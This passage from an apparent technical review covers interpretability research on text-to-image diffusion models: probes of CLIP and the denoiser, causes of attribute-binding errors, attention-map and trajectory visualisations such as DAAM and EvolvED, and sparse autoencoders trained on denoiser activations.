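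The probes also differ in size, which could account for much of the change. With the chosen settings, each CLIP probe had about 120 weights, while each probe of the U-Net's output had between 1,550 and 1,950. Cosines between randomly shuffled vectors of length $d$ have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt d$, so a pair passes the 5% threshold at a cosine of roughly $1.645/\sqrt d$, which is 0.15 for 120 weights and 0.04 for 1,750. Two attributes with a cosine of 0.1 would therefore count as "related" in the U-Net's output but "unrelated" in CLIP.

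### Is the denoiser only a visual decoder?

The ratings describe nouns, and the prompt is the noun. Everything that determines a rating is therefore in the prompt before the denoiser starts, and the denoiser can only make the rating easier or harder to read. This kind of experiment can't detect an attribute that the denoiser adds.

It even counts such attributes as errors. Suppose people rate "car" 2 for "is it red?", and one of the 50 generated cars is bright red. A probe that reads the colour correctly predicts 5 and is scored as wrong by 3. CLIP's vectors are identical for all 50 pictures, so this problem doesn't arise for probes on CLIP. Braunstein and colleagues plan to collect ratings of the generated images, which would remove the problem.

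Error may also be higher in the latent only because a linear probe is the wrong tool there. For example, if two neighbouring positions in a latent hold 1 for a light stripe and −1 for a dark one, a striped object can appear as (1, −1) or, shifted by one stripe, as (−1, 1), while a plain one is (0, 0). A linear probe that scores the first striped version above the plain object must score the second below it. Adding the squares of the two numbers would separate striped objects from plain ones. Objects appear in different places in different pictures, so many visible attributes probably have this problem in a latent. The error at the bottleneck may stay steady simply because CLIP's vectors enter the U-Net afresh at every step.

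The prompt also leaves many details open, such as whether a bear stands or sits, and the same CLIP vectors produce different bears from different noise. The denoiser has to settle these details as it generates the image, so researchers also test whether its activations reveal them. The probes support only the narrower claim that the general facts a noun implies are easiest to read linearly at CLIP's output.

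In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) added noise to the embedding of an important word or name, such as "Van Gogh", so that the picture no longer matched the prompt. They then copied in activations from an undisturbed run, one layer at a time, and checked whether the picture matched again. In CLIP's text encoder, only the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the disturbed phrase, restored the match. In the U-Net, several layers did, and which ones depended on the attribute. The U-Net's first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions, and a cross-attention layer in its middle block restored only actions.

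Basu and colleagues conclude that the U-Net stores knowledge about attributes in many places. However, the copied activations come from a run that received the intact prompt, so they already contain information from the text encoder. The experiment therefore shows which layers an attribute passes through, but not how much the U-Net contributed. The finding also depends on the model, since *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) reports that the same kind of tracing fails to pinpoint such layers in SDXL and DeepFloyd.

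### Why a colour lands on the wrong object

One-word prompts can't reveal the error users notice most, in which an attribute goes to the wrong object, as when "a red book and a yellow vase" produces a yellow book. In *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings*, Zarei, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) tested whether the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.4 can draw such scenes at all. They froze the U-Net and adjusted CLIP's vectors for a prompt to lower the denoising loss on correct pictures of the scene. A question-answering model then scored new pictures made from the adjusted vectors. The score rose from 0.36 to 0.75 for colour, from 0.43 to 0.73 for texture and from 0.36 to 0.59 for shape.

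So the U-Net can often put colours on the right objects when given suitable vectors. But those vectors were fitted to pictures, so they may contain layout information that no caption would provide. A single linear map, trained once and then applied to the vectors of any prompt, is a fairer test of what CLIP's output contains, and it raised the colour score by 16 points. Koishigarina and colleagues also needed only a linear map to make CLIP match colours to objects. In their synthetic scenes, probes on the text embedding still predicted each object's colour with an accuracy above 0.8 as the number of objects grew. Much of the problem therefore seems to be how CLIP arranges the information.

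### Swapping the vectors for "apple" and "blue apple"

Zhuang, Hu and Gao (2024) asked in *Magnet* which of the prompt's vectors give an object its colour. Stable Diffusion 1.4 always receives 77 vectors, so when a prompt is shorter, the program fills the remaining positions with copies of the end-of-text marker, known as padding. Padding comes after the prompt's words, so its vectors also contain information about them.

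Zhuang and colleagues encoded pairs of prompts such as "blue apple" and "apple", then replaced some of the first prompt's vectors with the corresponding vectors from the second. They always kept the vector for "blue". As long as the end-of-text and padding vectors came from "blue apple", the pictures looked unrealistic, like paintings. When those vectors came from "apple", the pictures became realistic, but the apple wasn't blue.

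Less unusual combinations show that the object's own vector matters too. For "green car" and "red cat", the colour remained when only the end-of-text and padding vectors came from the plain prompt. It disappeared when the vector for "car" or "cat" also came from the plain prompt, so the intact vector for "green" was not enough to make the car green.

Zhuang and colleagues divided the padding into three stretches and found that the colour appeared properly only if the first stretch, which includes the end-of-text vector, carried it. Similarity to the end-of-text vector falls along the padding, and it falls faster for "blue apple" than for "red chair". In a prompt with a bird and a car, the cross-attention maps of the two nouns stayed separate, while those of the padding covered both objects. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that colours leak from one object to another through the padding.

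The evidence for this is a few example pictures, and the swaps give the U-Net combinations of vectors that were absent from its training. *Padding Tone* (2025) also found that Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL hardly need the padding. Replacing it with vectors from a prompt made only of padding left the CLIP similarity between picture and prompt almost unchanged. Keeping just the end-of-text vector lowered that similarity only from 0.33 to 0.31 in Stable Diffusion 2 and from 0.34 to 0.30 in SDXL. Since Zhuang and colleagues usually swapped the end-of-text vector along with the padding, that vector may account for much of their result. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because they tested different versions and CLIP similarity barely changes when colours are swapped.

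Magnet's remedy leaves the padding alone and changes the vector c of each object:

$$\hat c=c+\alpha v^{+}-\beta v^{-}$$

For the banana in "a blue banana and a yellow sticker", $v^{+}$ is the vector for "banana" in "blue banana" minus the one in plain "banana", and $v^{-}$ is the same difference for "yellow banana". The edit moves the banana's vector towards blue and away from yellow. Bananas are so rarely blue that an estimate from "banana" alone is poor, so Zhuang and colleagues average the differences over five objects with similar vectors. The strengths α and β increase as the cosine between the last padding vector and the end-of-text vector falls. At a cosine of 0.7, α is 0.90 and β is 0.51, and at 0.5 they are 1.11 and 0.75.

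Human annotators judged 2,400 pictures from 240 prompts with two coloured objects. The share of drawn objects with the right colour rose from 59.1% to 74.0%, while the share of requested objects that appeared rose only from 65.8% to 68.6%. The denoiser did not change, so this is good evidence that the vectors at the nouns influence colour, whatever effect the padding has.

### Attention or word distance?

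If a text encoder links "brown" to "boat" in "a brown boat and a blue cat", its attention weights might show it. In *TIE*, Hong, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined the first attention layer of CLIP's text encoder, where the attention between two words seemed to identify the correct pairs almost perfectly. The attention scores reached an AUC of 0.980, meaning that a randomly chosen correct pair had a 98% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

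However, "brown" stands directly before "boat" and five words before "cat", and attention tends to be stronger between neighbouring words. Hong and colleagues therefore subtracted the part of each score that word distance alone predicts, and the AUC fell to 0.648. Comparing correct and wrong pairs at equal distances gave 0.634, and a second, larger CLIP encoder gave similar results. Attention in this layer contains some information about which words belong together, but most of the high first figure came from word order in the prompts.

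The effect on the picture still depends on the layer. When Hong and colleagues hid the attribute word from other positions in the first layer, the share of pictures that lacked the requested concept rose by 58.5 percentage points, compared with 1.0 point when they did so in a middle layer. Hiding words such as "a" in the first layer changed the final vectors 8.4 times as much as hiding the attribute word did but raised the share by only 1.5 points, so the size of the change alone can't explain the effect.

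This matches the single layer that Basu and colleagues found by restoring activations. Both results suggest that information about an attribute passes from its word to other tokens in the first layer, so blocking the word after that is too late. Neither result shows that the first layer determines which object gets the attribute, because if information about a colour never leaves its word, no object gets that colour.

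The second object in a prompt and its attribute also go missing more often than the first. Hong and colleagues found that the vectors of later words tend to lie closer to the average direction of all CLIP's token vectors, which helps explain the difference. Turning a concept's vector towards that average raised the share of missing concepts from 27.3% to 35.7%, and turning it away lowered the share to 22.3%. Turning it by the same amount in random directions made almost no difference.

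Hong and colleagues built a correction called TIE on these findings. It strengthens vectors at risk of being ignored, mixes each attribute's vector with its object's by an amount that depends on their attention score, and pushes unrelated pairs apart. In SDXL, TIE raised the colour score from 0.594 to 0.700, compared with 0.683 for Magnet. This improvement doesn't show that attention can identify pairs, because TIE uses a grammar parser to determine which words belong together.

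### Generators with other text encoders

In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which adds T5 to its CLIP encoders, TIE raised the colour score only from 0.784 to 0.794. T5 is a plausible reason for the higher starting score. Its tokens can draw on words in both directions, so the token for "red" can include information from the noun that follows. Zarei and colleagues also counted the layers in which an object drew more on the other object's attribute than on its own, using 780 colour prompts and 582 texture prompts, and found far fewer in T5 than in CLIP. But Stable Diffusion 3.5 also has a new denoiser, which may explain some of the improvement.

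Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, studied FLUX, whose main text encoder is T5. They kept the vectors of one word or phrase, replaced all the others with padding vectors and generated images from the result. One or two tokens usually carried a whole phrase. In "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", for example, the vector at "Gate" was enough to produce the bridge. The vectors of one phrase usually carried no content from another. The vector at "dog" in "a green dog" produced a dog with no green, and one phrase's content appeared in the image generated from the other in only 10.7% of 15,950 pairs of phrases.

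If the vector for "dog" contains no green, FLUX's denoiser presumably has to connect the colour to the dog, so it does more to assign colours than the denoiser in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The same test worked less well on SDXL-Turbo, which uses CLIP, because the summary token held most of the meaning, leaving little in the individual words.

When phrases do mix in T5, the model can misread the prompt. For example, "Bats fly around a baseball stadium" produced baseball bats. Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 prompts with an obvious meaning that the model got wrong. In 93% of them, the ambiguous phrase's vectors already had the wrong sense when the full prompt was encoded, but the right sense when the phrase was encoded alone. Putting the vectors from the phrase alone into the full prompt's encoding cut misreadings from 94% to 14% in FLUX-schnell and from 79% to 20% in FLUX-dev. Because the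 collection consists of ambiguous words, the 93% is weak evidence about other kinds of failure, such as missing objects.

In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, it is also harder to separate the text encoder's contribution from the denoiser's, because the denoiser keeps updating the text vectors. *Padding Tone* reports that FLUX's padding vectors contain almost nothing about the prompt when they leave the text encoder. The paper then compares a normal run of the denoiser with a parallel run in which only the padding vectors from the normal run could influence the picture, at every attention block and every step. The resulting pictures had an average CLIP similarity of 0.72 to those from the full prompt, against 0.46 for padding that had never been processed with a prompt. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", the padding produced a cosy style but did not match the rest of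 the prompt. The padding can only have acquired this style information inside the denoiser, so a probe that finds "cosy" at a text position in FLUX may be detecting information that the denoiser added.

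## How can the denoising process be drawn for many images at once?

The simplest drawing of the denoising process is a strip of pictures from one generation, saved every few steps. A second strip underneath can show the predicted clean image at the same steps. If the model is generating a sofa, for example, the strips work well once the sofa's outline is visible. Before that, the noisy pictures look like static and the predicted clean images look like smudges, so a viewer may conclude that nothing has happened yet.

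That conclusion can be wrong. In *EvolvED*, Prasad, van Gorp and colleagues (2024) found that an image classifier could separate unfinished images of sharks from those of fruit in the first 10% of the process, because the sharks were bluish and the fruit reddish. A strip also shows only one generation, which isn't enough to tell a regular pattern from an accident of the starting noise. But 1,000 generations saved at 11 steps each make 11,000 pictures, too many to look through, so the drawing has to replace each picture with something smaller.

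### Maps for single words

For any word in the prompt, a U-Net's cross-attention gives a separate heat map for every attention head, layer and step. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, enlarge all of them to the size of the finished picture and add them up:

$$D_k(x,y)=\sum_t\sum_l\sum_h A_k^{t,l,h}(x,y)$$

Here $A_k^{t,l,h}(x,y)$ is the attention from the pixel at (x, y) to word k at step t, in layer l and head h. Keeping only the pixels whose total attention is at least some fraction of the highest total gives an outline of the object, and 40% worked best.

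The method, called DAAM, was tested on pictures that Stable Diffusion 2.0 generated from 100 captions. The score for an object is the number of pixels inside both the area DAAM marks and a hand-drawn outline of the object, divided by the number inside either. If DAAM marks 80 pixels, the object covers 100 and they share 60, the score is 60/120 = 0.5. For 80 common kinds of object, DAAM averaged 0.648. Marking the whole picture scored 0.204, and the best network trained to segment those 80 kinds scored 0.840.

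Human raters also judged maps for other words, rating those for adjectives, verbs and nouns about "good" and those for numerals and adverbs closer to "fair". Tang and colleagues dropped a word if any of its three raters called it too abstract, so the ratings are little help in judging maps for words such as "the".

The maps for descriptive adjectives spread far beyond the noun. This spread reflects a real effect of the adjective, because the whole picture changed when Tang and colleagues kept the layout fixed and changed only the adjective. Still, a word's map can miss part of the word's effect. In "a red leather sofa", the vector at "sofa" can also carry the colour, so some of the red can reach the picture through "sofa", which the map for "red" leaves out.

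Adding up all the heads also blurs differences between them. Park, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, averaged only the 30 heads most relevant to animals, out of 128 in Stable Diffusion 1.4. On 100 pictures of animals, this scored 0.777, compared with 0.754 for DAAM. However, they chose 30 because it did best on this same test. At the same cut-off, 20 heads scored 0.700 and 40 scored 0.741, both below DAAM. The comparison with the 30 least relevant heads, which scored 0.617, is more convincing. So is an example in which the model drew both a rodent and a computer mouse on a desk. For the word "mouse", the "animal" heads highlighted the rodent, and the "electronics" heads highlighted the device.

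### One map per step

Because DAAM adds up the steps, it can't show when a word's map settled. Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, keep the steps apart. They ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 60 prompts with the same 16 noise seeds each, and measured how spread out each word's map was at each of 30 steps. If $p_i$ is the share of the word's attention at position i, the measure is the entropy

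$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Attention spread evenly over four positions has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39, and attention on a single position has an entropy of 0. A compact map can jump across the picture without changing its entropy, so they also plot how much each map differs from the one before. For pairs of words, they draw the overlap and the difference between the two maps. In "a red apple on a wooden table", the map for "apple" stays on the fruit while the map for "table" spreads over the surface below it.

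The interface divides every generation into four phases. Xiao and Legrady chose that number themselves and call the phases a reading aid. Most of the eight people in their pilot study counted four phases, but this isn't evidence that the process has four, since the interface had already divided it that way. They also warn that users may take the attention maps as proof of cause and effect. If the map for "bird" narrows to a smaller area at step 12, the model may have fixed the bird's position by then, but attention alone doesn't show that the bird would stay in place if the word were changed afterwards.

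### Word maps in transformer denoisers

The joint attention steps in FLUX also provide attention weights between image patches and words, but only for words in the prompt. Adding "sky" to the prompt to get its attention map would change the image.

Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, get round this by adding extra word vectors that can read the picture without affecting it. T5 encodes each extra word, and every block then updates its vector with the same weights that it uses for the prompt. The extra words draw on the image patches and on one another, but the patches and the prompt ignore them. To make the map, Helbling and colleagues compare the vectors that come out of the attention step:

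$$\text{map}=\text{softmax}(o_x\,o_c^{T})$$

where $o_x$ holds the outputs for the patches and $o_c$ those for the extra words. They average the maps over the last 10 of the 18 blocks that keep text and image in separate streams.

They tested it by adding noise to real photographs and passing them through FLUX. The scores are again overlap divided by total area.

| Method and model | One main object | Several objects |
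|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention, FLUX | 0.710 | 0.514 |
| Attention weights, FLUX | 0.599 | 0.270 |
| DAAM, SDXL | 0.646 | 0.110 |
| Patch contributions (TextSpan), CLIP | 0.545 | 0.381 |

The attention outputs evidently locate objects much better than the same model's attention weights. The maps were best at a middle noise level, which Helbling and colleagues then used throughout. The scores therefore apply to photographs at that one noise level and don't show how reliable the maps are early in a generation.

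The softmax also makes every map depend on which words are in the list. If a patch has dot products of 3 with "dog" and 1 with "sky", "dog" gets 88% of the patch. It also gets 88% if the dot products are −3 and −5, although neither word fits. Helbling and colleagues reduce this problem by always including general words such as "background" and "grass".

Video generators add another dimension to the maps. The web tool in *Attention of a Kiss* (2025) first shows one map per word and step, averaged over layers and heads, and then lets the user view the map for a single head in a single layer.

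### A path for each picture

Word maps show where things are in one picture. To compare many pictures, we can turn each picture saved during denoising into a vector and plot it as a dot, so that the dots from one generation form a path. The vectors have thousands of entries, so a two-dimensional plot can't preserve all the relations between them, and the plotting method determines which are kept. UMAP, a popular choice, links each vector to its nearest neighbours and arranges the dots so that linked ones stay close together.

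Lee, Hoover and colleagues (2023) used UMAP in *Diffusion Explainer*, a teaching tool for Stable Diffusion. They computed one map from the unfinished images at all steps, for 13 prompts and their variants, several guidance scales and several noise seeds. A user can compare the paths across the map of two prompts that differ in a few words. For example, adding "pixar character" to a prompt for an adorable bunny keeps the bunny's pose but makes it more like a cartoon, and the two paths diverge.

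Lee and colleagues varied UMAP's number of neighbours from 5 to 30, its minimum distance between dots from 0.1 to 0.99, and its random seed, and saw no significant effect on which dots were close together. They don't report the same for distances between remote parts of the map. A user therefore has more reason to trust that two neighbouring pictures are similar than that one pair of paths ends twice as far apart as another.

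In a study with 56 non-experts, 44 preferred the tool to a popular blog post. Participants rated the paths the least useful of eight features, though still 3.96 out of 5. They were asked whether they liked the map and felt they learned from it, but the study didn't test whether they read it correctly.

Lee and colleagues placed the unfinished pictures on the map using the model's own representation, which can still put pictures of the same thing far apart. Two tigers in different positions can differ at almost every pixel, while a tiger and a ball of similar colours may differ less. When Prasad and colleagues laid out raw pictures in this way, colours separated but birds, balls and tigers did not, even where a person could easily tell them apart.

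### How EvolvED works

EvolvED, which Prasad and colleagues first called Tree of Diffusion Life, deals with this by passing every image through a network chosen to suit the question being asked. The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a question, such as when different animals become distinct, and write prompts that vary the relevant attributes.
2. Generate many pictures per prompt and save the noisy picture, the predicted clean image or both at regular steps.
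3. Turn each saved picture into a vector with a feature extractor, for example CLIP or a classifier.
4. Arrange the vectors in two dimensions, with one ring or column for each step.

The arrangement builds on t-SNE, which tries to keep each point's neighbours. For the vectors $h_i$ at one step, t-SNE first computes how large a share of i's neighbourhood belongs to j:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\|h_i-h_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(-\|h_i-h_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

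Suppose $\sigma_i$ is 1 and three other pictures are at distances 1, 2 and 4. Their shares are 82%, 18% and 0.05%. Averaging the shares in both directions, and dividing by the number of pictures, gives one similarity $p_{ij}$ per pair. On the plot, where i and j have positions $l_i$ and $l_j$, the corresponding similarity is

$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\|l_i-l_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\ne m}(1+\|l_k-l_m\|^2)^{-1}}$$

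and t-SNE moves the dots to minimize

$$C_s=\sum_{i\ne j}p_{ij}\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

This cost is high when two similar pictures end up far apart. EvolvED computes it separately for every step, averages the results, and adds two terms:

$$C=C_s+C_d+\gamma\,C_a$$

The displacement term $C_d$ holds each step in place. In the column layout, every dot from step t contributes

$$-\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-\bar x_t)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

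where x is the dot's horizontal position and $\bar x_t$ the centre of the column. The cost is lowest at the centre, so dots move towards it. The ring layout uses the distance from the middle of the plot instead of x. During the calculation σ shrinks from 20 to 10, which lets the dots move freely at first and then tightens the bands.

The alignment term $C_a$ keeps each picture's path from jumping about. For columns it is the squared difference in height between a picture's dots at consecutive steps. For rings it is

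$$1-\left|\cos\frac{\theta_t-\theta_{t-1}}{2}\right|$$

where θ is the angle of the dot around the ring. A turn of 60 degrees costs 0.13, and a move to the opposite side costs the maximum of 1. The weight γ is 0.05 for rings and 0.2 for columns. Without this term, t-SNE may put the dogs at the top of one ring and at the bottom of the next for no reason other than chance.

Columns give every step the same space, although the early steps have little structure to show, while rings give the later steps more space. Rings also have no ends, so they avoid the problem that a dot at either end of a column has neighbours on only one side.

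### Sharks, planes and tigers in GLIDE

Prasad and colleagues first applied EvolvED to GLIDE, an older OpenAI generator that works on pixels. They generated 1,000 pictures from ten ImageNet classes (tiger, bird, car, fruit, building, dog, shark, ball, plane and table). GLIDE took 100 steps to generate each picture, and they kept the image from every tenth step, along with the starting noise. They extracted features from these noisy images with an ImageNet classifier designed to be robust to corrupted pictures.

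The shortest 5% of paths belonged mainly to sharks and fruit, whose colours set them apart almost from the start. Dogs and tigers on grass began as one group and split later. The planes took longer paths and ended in two groups, one in the air and one on the ground. With 40 of the 100 steps left, the planes in the air lay near the birds and those on the ground lay near the cars.

Prasad and colleagues conclude that the model determines the surroundings first and the details later. The map is consistent with this, but the order may partly reflect what the classifier can detect, since a large green area is easier to recognize under noise than a tiger's stripes.

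### Faces and cats in Stable Diffusion

For the second case, they used Stable Diffusion to generate faces from 48 prompts, covering every combination of young or old, man or woman, three hair colours, two eye colours, and a necklace or none. They generated 50 pictures per prompt and plotted 11 of the 40 denoising steps for each picture, so the map had 26,400 dots. This time they applied CLIP to the predicted clean images.

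The dots for women and men had separated by the third ring, and those for young and old people by the fourth. Among young people, hair colours separated about halfway through, grey before blonde and brown. Among old people, hair colours stayed mixed because the model often gave them grey hair even when the prompt asked for brown or blonde. The dots are coloured by prompt, not by picture, so a mixed group can mean either that a word in the prompt had no effect or that it hasn't taken effect yet. One has to look at the pictures to tell which.

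They repeated the face experiment with a different scheduler, the rule that decides how much noise to remove at each step. With the standard DDPM scheduler, the groups formed gradually. With Euler Ancestral, hair colours were jumbled for the first 40% of the steps and then separated quickly. The denoiser was the same in both, so what a given ring shows depends on the scheduler as well as the model. Part of the contrast may arise because the two schedulers reach a given level of noise at different steps. Plotting rings by noise level would remove that mismatch.

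In the third case, the prompts asked for cats in general, for domestic or wild cats, and for photographs or paintings in various styles. Pictures from "a cat" followed nearly the same paths as those from "a realistic photo of a domestic cat". Wild cats split off about 30% of the way through, and Cubist paintings at about 20%. Prasad and colleagues suggest that the training data contains mostly domestic cats. The finished pictures alone would have shown the skew towards domestic cats, but the map also shows that the two prompts lead to similar previews for nearly the whole process.

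Lowering the guidance scale from 7.5 to 3 made the domestic cats more varied and slower to form a group. Their paths now partly overlapped those of the wild cats. The wild cats and the Cubist paintings changed much less.

### Does the layout keep the right neighbours?

Reducing the vectors to positions on rings could place dissimilar images next to each other. Prasad and colleagues checked for this in the GLIDE case with two existing measures, using seven neighbours per dot. Trustworthiness falls when a dot's nearest neighbours on the plot weren't near it among the original vectors, and continuity falls when original neighbours are far apart on the plot.

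The paper compares EvolvED with a single t-SNE map of all the steps and with a separate t-SNE map for each step. EvolvED's trustworthiness was similar to that of the separate maps. Its continuity was slightly lower, mainly in the early, noisy steps, because a narrow ring has less room than a full plane. Adding the alignment term lowered both measures only slightly. The single map recovered neighbours worst and made it hard to follow a group from step to step.

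These results support reading neighbours on a ring as pictures that are similar by the extractor's measure, but they can't show that this measure is right. No user study tested whether people draw correct conclusions from the plots.

### CLIP or a robust classifier?

To choose an extractor, Prasad and colleagues compared maps of the same GLIDE pictures made with CLIP and with a robust classifier. On noisy pictures, CLIP grouped unrelated dogs and cars together in the early steps and gave useful groups only in the last 30 to 40% of the process, while the robust classifier grouped dogs and tigers on green backgrounds in the early steps. Both worked well on predicted clean images. The researchers recommend a robust extractor for noisy pictures and, for any pictures, an extractor that suits the subject. An ImageNet classifier, for example, would be a poor choice for medical scans.

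Both maps of the noisy pictures came from the same 1,000 generations, yet the groups appear at different steps. The generator can't explain that difference, so at least one of the maps shows when an extractor could first recognize the groups despite the noise. A late separation on such a map may mean that the generator settled the attribute late, or only that the extractor could not detect it earlier.

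Prasad and colleagues judged the extractors by eye, and partly by whether the groups started mixed and became distinct later, as they expected. A more direct test of an extractor's limits would be to add noise to finished pictures of dogs and tigers and check whether the extractor can still tell them apart. If it fails at the noise level of the fourth ring, a mixed fourth ring is not evidence that the generator had not yet separated dogs from tigers.

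### How to read the rings

EvolvED would draw rings for any data, even 11 batches of unrelated photographs, so the rings themselves aren't a finding. It lays out every step at the same radius, then stretches the circles to different sizes. Two groups 30 degrees apart are about 10 units apart on a ring with a radius of 20, but about 105 units apart at a radius of 200. Groups therefore seem to move apart towards the edge even if the angle between them never changes. Comparing angles avoids this, as does the column layout.

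Distances between groups mean little in a t-SNE plot. In the example above, the picture at distance 4 had a share of 0.05%. Moving it to distance 8 would make its share practically zero but barely change the quantity t-SNE minimises, so the plot does little to distinguish fairly different pictures from extremely different ones. The sizes of groups are also unreliable, because t-SNE sets a separate $\sigma_i$ for each point, larger where neighbours are sparse, which evens out tight and loose groups. The same caution applies to UMAP, which is also built around nearest neighbours.

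A ring adds another restriction, because each group can have only one group on each side. If planes resemble birds, cars and sharks equally, one of the three has to be further away. One should check the similarities among the original vectors before interpreting the planes that lie near birds.

Smooth paths are weak evidence of gradual change, because the alignment term rewards them. A path that swings across the ring despite that term is more informative, and so is a difference between two classes in the same plot, because the term applies equally to both. Rerunning the layout with other random seeds would also help. Claims about timing are better tested by training a probe on the extractor's vectors at each step, because its accuracy, unlike a plot, can be compared with a known chance level.

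### Tools for changing a generation

These problems don't arise if the data has only two dimensions to begin with. *Diffusion Explorer* (2025) trains tiny diffusion models on such data in the browser and animates the points as they move from noise to their final positions. The distances on the screen are the real distances, but the data is a toy example rather than images.

Other recent tools let users intervene in a real generator. In *Patch Explorer* (Grabe, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, 2025), the user picks a single cross-attention head, a layer and a step, then inspects and changes what the head does to each patch of the image. Grabe and colleagues report that individual heads can capture something as specific as a unicorn's horn, and that a user can add the horn to a horse. Such an edit tests whether the head's output affects the picture, which a heat map can only suggest. Repeating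 the edit at different steps shows when the head affects the picture.

*DreamReader* (2026) extends this approach to the text encoder, the U-Net, the latents at each step and the decoder. It also offers three kinds of intervention that, according to the paper, had not been applied to image generators before. The first trains a small edit confined to a few directions in the activations, the second steers generation with a classifier's gradient, and the third maps a component of one model onto the corresponding component of another.

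## Which attributes can sparse autoencoders find inside the denoiser?

EvolvED's maps show what CLIP or a classifier can detect in an unfinished picture. To find out what the denoiser itself represents, researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on its activations. As with SAEs trained on CLIP, two training runs may produce different units.

The middle layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5's U-Net has 8 by 8 positions, so it produces 3,200 vectors per image over 50 denoising steps. Most studies treat each position as a separate example, so a unit can activate on a dog in one corner but not on grass in another.

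The denoising steps are harder to handle, because the same layer receives almost pure noise at first and a nearly finished picture at the end. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) uses a separate dictionary for each step, but then the units of different steps don't correspond. A single dictionary keeps the units comparable but has to fit vectors that change a great deal. Still, a dictionary trained on one step sometimes works on others. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a fast version of SDXL, while it generated pictures in a single step. The SAEs also worked on four-step generation and on ordinary SDXL without further training.

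### Postures, breeds and grass

In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025) compared the layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They added noise to real photographs and passed them through the denoiser with an empty prompt. They then averaged each layer's activations over all positions and trained an SAE with 32 active units per picture. On photographs of 37 breeds of cats and dogs, units in the bottleneck responded to how the animals were placed, such as dogs in profile or animals on a blanket. Units two blocks later responded to single breeds, such as Persian cats, and units in the block after that responded to textures, such as grass.

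To measure this, Kim and colleagues computed the standard deviation of the class numbers of the ten photographs that most activated each unit. The average was 8.59 for the layer with the breed units and between 9.48 and 9.90 for the others. This is weak evidence, because the breeds are numbered arbitrarily and ten photographs picked at random would have a standard deviation of about 10.

In a second test, which gave clearer results, Kim and colleagues trained a small classifier on the activations, without an SAE, to identify the breed. The noise scale runs from 0 (clean) to 1,000.

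| Denoiser and layer | Accuracy at noise level 25 | Accuracy at noise level 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, bottleneck | 69.97% | 68.03% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, two blocks later | 88.61% | 86.89% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, bottleneck | 56.80% | 56.15% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, two blocks later | 84.74% | 81.77% |
| DiT (a transformer), middle block | 88.61% | 83.02% |

The best layer depends on how fine the distinction is. For Caltech-101, which contains very different objects, the bottleneck had the purest units (9.35, against 21.33 two blocks later, where lower is purer), probably because an outline is enough to tell a sailing ship from an elephant. These units were purest at noise level 200, while the breed units were purest at 25. In DiT, the middle block had the most breed-specific units, but no block had units for posture. Kim and colleagues suggest that transformers have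 less spatial structure built into their architecture than U-Nets.

On aircraft models, their classifier scored 65.07%, compared with 35.2% for an earlier classifier that used the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 2.0. OpenCLIP scored 42.75% without training on aircraft. But on the pets, OpenCLIP scored 94.39% without training on them, well above the denoiser's best result.

### A good reconstruction from very few units

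SAEs can be harder to train on larger generators. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on FLUX.1 Schnell, a version of FLUX that can generate a picture in one step. More than 99% of the units were dead, meaning that they hardly ever activated. This seems to be because a few directions in FLUX's activations vary far more than the rest. Suppose one direction varies by about 100 and another by about 1. A 10% error in the first adds 100 to the squared error, while ignoring the second adds only 1, so training uses nearly all the units for the first. After Shabalin and colleagues rescaled the directions to have equal variance, fewer than 30% of the units were dead.

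An SAE can reconstruct its inputs accurately even when few of its units ever activate. In *D-SCOPE*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 SAEs on two other one-step transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. One SAE explained 99.97% of the variance, but only 1.5% of its units activated on any of 256,000 vectors. Subtracting the average activation before training generally made more units activate.

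Shabalin and colleagues also tested whether the SAE's units are easier to describe than FLUX's own neurons. For each unit or neuron, they showed Gemini the pictures that activated it most, with the active areas marked, and asked for a description. In a separate prompt, they asked Gemini whether individual pictures fitted that description. The SAE's units generally scored higher than the neurons, though a few neurons scored extremely high.

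A simpler method called ITDA scored about as well as the SAE. Its dictionary consists of activation vectors copied from the data and takes minutes to build. On inspection, ITDA's entries mostly captured colours, textures and regions, while the SAE's units captured objects such as hats and faces, a difference the scores did not reflect.

### Telling the dictionary which step it is

Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, train one dictionary for all steps but adjust each activation x to the step t first:

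$$x_{\text{mod}}=x\,(1+\text{scale}(t))+\text{shift}(t)$$

A small network computes the scale and shift. For example, if activations at a noisy step are half as large as later ones, a scale of 1 doubles them so that the same units can handle both.

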